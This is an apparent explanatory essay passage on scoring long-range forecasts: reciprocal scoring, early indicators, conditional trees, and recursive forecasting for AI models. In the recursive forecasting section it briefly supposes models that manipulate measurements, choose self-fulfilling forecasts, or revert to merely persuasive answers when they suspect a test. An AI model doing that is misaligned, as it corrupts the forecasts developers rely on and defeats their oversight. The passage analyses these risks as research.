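On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 in the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 in the group paid for predicting the panel (reciprocal scoring), and −0.34 in the group with no incentive. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy (p = 0.03). The 17 superforecasters did better than all three groups on the main measure, with −0.87.

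People in the reciprocal group probably gave their own best guesses, since they had little idea what the superforecasters thought. Their median forecast for new Covid-19 cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 from the group paid for accuracy, while the superforecasters' own median was about 75,000. The experiment shows that the incentive makes ordinary people try harder on questions a few weeks away, but it is weaker evidence about how the incentive affects experts who know each other's views and are forecasting outcomes in 2050.

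A second study used the method on questions that will never resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

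They were much less accurate about total deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but just under 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If each team's median was close to the combined one, a forecaster who had correctly said 379,000 would have received a smaller bonus than one who said 280,000.

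Any error that both groups share has this effect. Write each group's forecast as the truth, plus an error s that the groups have in common, plus an error of its own, a or b. The gap between the groups is

(truth + s + a) − (truth + s + b) = a − b.

An error that all the forecasters share cancels out, so the score can't detect it, however large it is. Long-range questions are probably the most prone to such errors, because everyone has read the same few analyses and nobody has had feedback.

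The problem is also serious for AI. Two copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly, and Spiro found that models from different companies make similar errors too. Using a human panel instead would penalise an AI system for knowing something that the panel doesn't. Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem among people, where a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language might ignore it because the other team won't have seen it. They reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. A large panel therefore helps with obscure articles, but not if the AI system's advantage is reasoning that no panel member can reproduce.

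Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they share a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. Karger and colleagues show that this shortcut fails if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work. They also recommend keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate. In a survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

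### Early indicators

Another approach is to score forecasts of near-term events that should change the long-range forecast. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. A possible warning sign is that by 2030, AI systems prevent a substantial share of some country's citizens from voting or using their money. The forecaster thinks this has a 20% chance of happening if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the warning sign appears, the chance of catastrophe becomes

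(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 31%.

If the sign doesn't appear, the chance falls to 8.6%. The forecaster should give the sign a 6.5% chance of appearing, and organisers can score that forecast in 2030.

The forecast will therefore most likely change very little. Learning whether the sign appears would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score on the catastrophe question by 0.003, about 3% of the 0.09 improvement from learning the answer to the question itself.

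In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar calculation to look for better indicators. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance. A conditional tree is a diagram of these estimates, with a branch for each possible answer.

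The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The most informative question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that people failed to respond to effectively, provided 6.3% of the maximum possible information. The question on the warning sign about voting and money provided 3.6%, and the most informative question from the sites provided 0.28%.

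These figures measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. The superforecasters and the experts also disagreed about which events mattered. The superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause extinction, tended to look for concrete harm. The experts, who were more worried, put more weight on whether AI had become very capable and whether developers had made it safe. Whoever chooses the indicators could therefore favour one side without meaning to.

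A forecaster can do well on the indicators and still be badly wrong about 2100. Suppose a second forecaster also gives the warning sign a 6.5% chance, but thinks the sign is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Both forecasters get the same score in 2030. If the sign appears, the first raises their forecast to 31% and the second stays at 10%, and no result from 2030 can show which response was right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions had almost no relation to their views about 2100.

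In 2030, organisers can check whether forecasters update as they said they would. A forecaster who planned to move to 31% but doesn't move at all should have to explain why. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) makes this check possible by collecting forecasts on the 2100 question, four of the best indicators, and the 2100 question conditional on each indicator.

One good indicator is rarely enough. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends clusters of indicators that are each strongly linked to the distant event but only weakly correlated with each other. It also recommends pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. If the reciprocal scores favour one group of forecasters and the early indicators favour another, that would suggest at least one of the scores isn't tracking accuracy.

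### Recursive forecasting

Arun proposes a method for the kind of model described earlier, which optimizes only for rewards that arrive soon after it answers. Developers ask for a chain of short forecasts instead of one distant forecast. At each step the model predicts its own next forecast, and only the last step depends on the outcome. In Arun's example, developers ask the model in August 2032 who will win the presidential election on November 7. The probabilities below are invented.

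1. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will predict on September 7 about its October 7 forecast. It says 58% for one of the candidates.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7. It says 62%. The August answer was four points off, so its penalty is 0.04² = 0.0016.
3. On October 7, they ask for the chance that the candidate will win. It says 70%, and the September answer gets a penalty of 0.08² = 0.0064.
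4. On November 7, the candidate wins, and the October answer gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09.

The model receives the reward for each forecast within a month. Working backward from October shows why honest forecasts should earn the highest expected reward. The outcome decides the October forecast's score, so the model does best in October by reporting the true probability. In September, new polls might be equally likely to move the October forecast to 80% or 40%. The best September forecast is then the average, 60%, which is also the candidate's true chance of winning as of September. The same reasoning applies in August.

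The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems to estimate how well things will turn out. That technique adjusts each estimate towards the next one instead of waiting for the final result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. (The full formula also includes immediate rewards and a discount for later ones, neither of which is needed here.) With α = 0.1, the model's forecast for a situation like the one in August would move from 58% to 58.4%. Temporal difference learning is meant to make a system more capable. Arun's main aim is to get a capable model to use the ability it already has, by explaining the scheme to it, so the method might work even before any training.

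A small bias can grow along the chain. Suppose the candidate's true chance is 50% throughout, but the model always adds two points to the candidate's chance. Its October forecast is 52%. In September, it correctly predicts that October forecast, adds two points, and gives 54%. Its August forecast is 56%, which is six points too high. But the August forecast is scored against the September one, only two points away, so the bias adds just 0.0004 to its penalty. If it were scored against the outcome, the bias would add 0.0036.

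Arun expects training to correct such biases, because each one produces an error that developers can measure within a month. That seems right for the early steps. If the model's forecasts typically move by ten points a month, about 200 chains would be enough to reliably detect a two-point bias in August or September. Bias in the last step is much harder to detect, because the outcome is either yes or no. If the true chances are near 50%, detecting a two-point bias in October would take about 4,900 elections. Unlike these biases, a lack of ability affects the forecast only once, however long the chain is.

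Longer horizons make the problem worse. A monthly chain from December 2026 to December 2050 has 288 steps, so a bias of only 0.1 percentage points per step would add up to about 29 points. A model could also forecast 30% every month and get a perfect score on the first 287 steps, regardless of the true probability. Using one step a year would shorten the chain to 24 steps, but this would help only if rewards a year away influence the model's forecasts.

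Arun's post sets several conditions for the method to work:

- Developers must be able to measure the final outcome reliably and keep control of the rewards until then. If the model expects someone to fake the measurement, it will predict the fake. If it expects AI systems to seize control first, it will predict whatever those systems would reward.
- The forecast must have little effect on the outcome, or the model may choose a self-fulfilling forecast. In Arun's example, an AI predicts that companies will abandon their cautious schedules, and each company speeds up because it has read the prediction.
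- The model must believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it suspects that it is in a test and that nobody will score the later steps, it may go back to writing answers that merely look good.
- Nobody should train another AI system to get good forecasts from this one. That system could learn to manipulate the measurements instead of improving the result.

The post reports no experiment, so the case for the method is theoretical. Developers could test it now on questions that resolve in twelve weeks. They would train one copy of a model on a weekly chain and another on the final outcomes alone, then compare their twelve-week forecasts on new questions. Adding a third copy, rewarded according to a grader's opinion, would show whether the chain prevents the persuasive but inaccurate answers that Arun worries about.

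### Which scores still depend on an outcome

| Interim score | What the forecast has to match | When the score is ready | Outcome needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The forecaster's answers to related questions | At once | None |
| Reciprocal | The other group's median | Once both groups have answered | None |
| Early indicators | Near-term events | When those events resolve | The near-term ones |
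| Recursive | The forecaster's next forecast | After each step | The final one |

Consistency checks and reciprocal scoring don't need an outcome, so they work even for questions that will never resolve, such as how many people a different policy would have saved. For the same reason, a forecaster can score perfectly on either one indefinitely while being wrong. Early indicators test forecasts against real events, but how those events relate to the distant outcome remains a matter of judgment until the question resolves. Recursive forecasting depends most directly on the final outcome, because without it the model could predict anything as long as its prediction stayed the same.

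The first evidence on whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate over several years could come in 2028. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by then, and anyone who keeps the models' original forecasts will be able to score them for both consistency and accuracy. The first of McCaslin and colleagues' indicators resolve in 2030.
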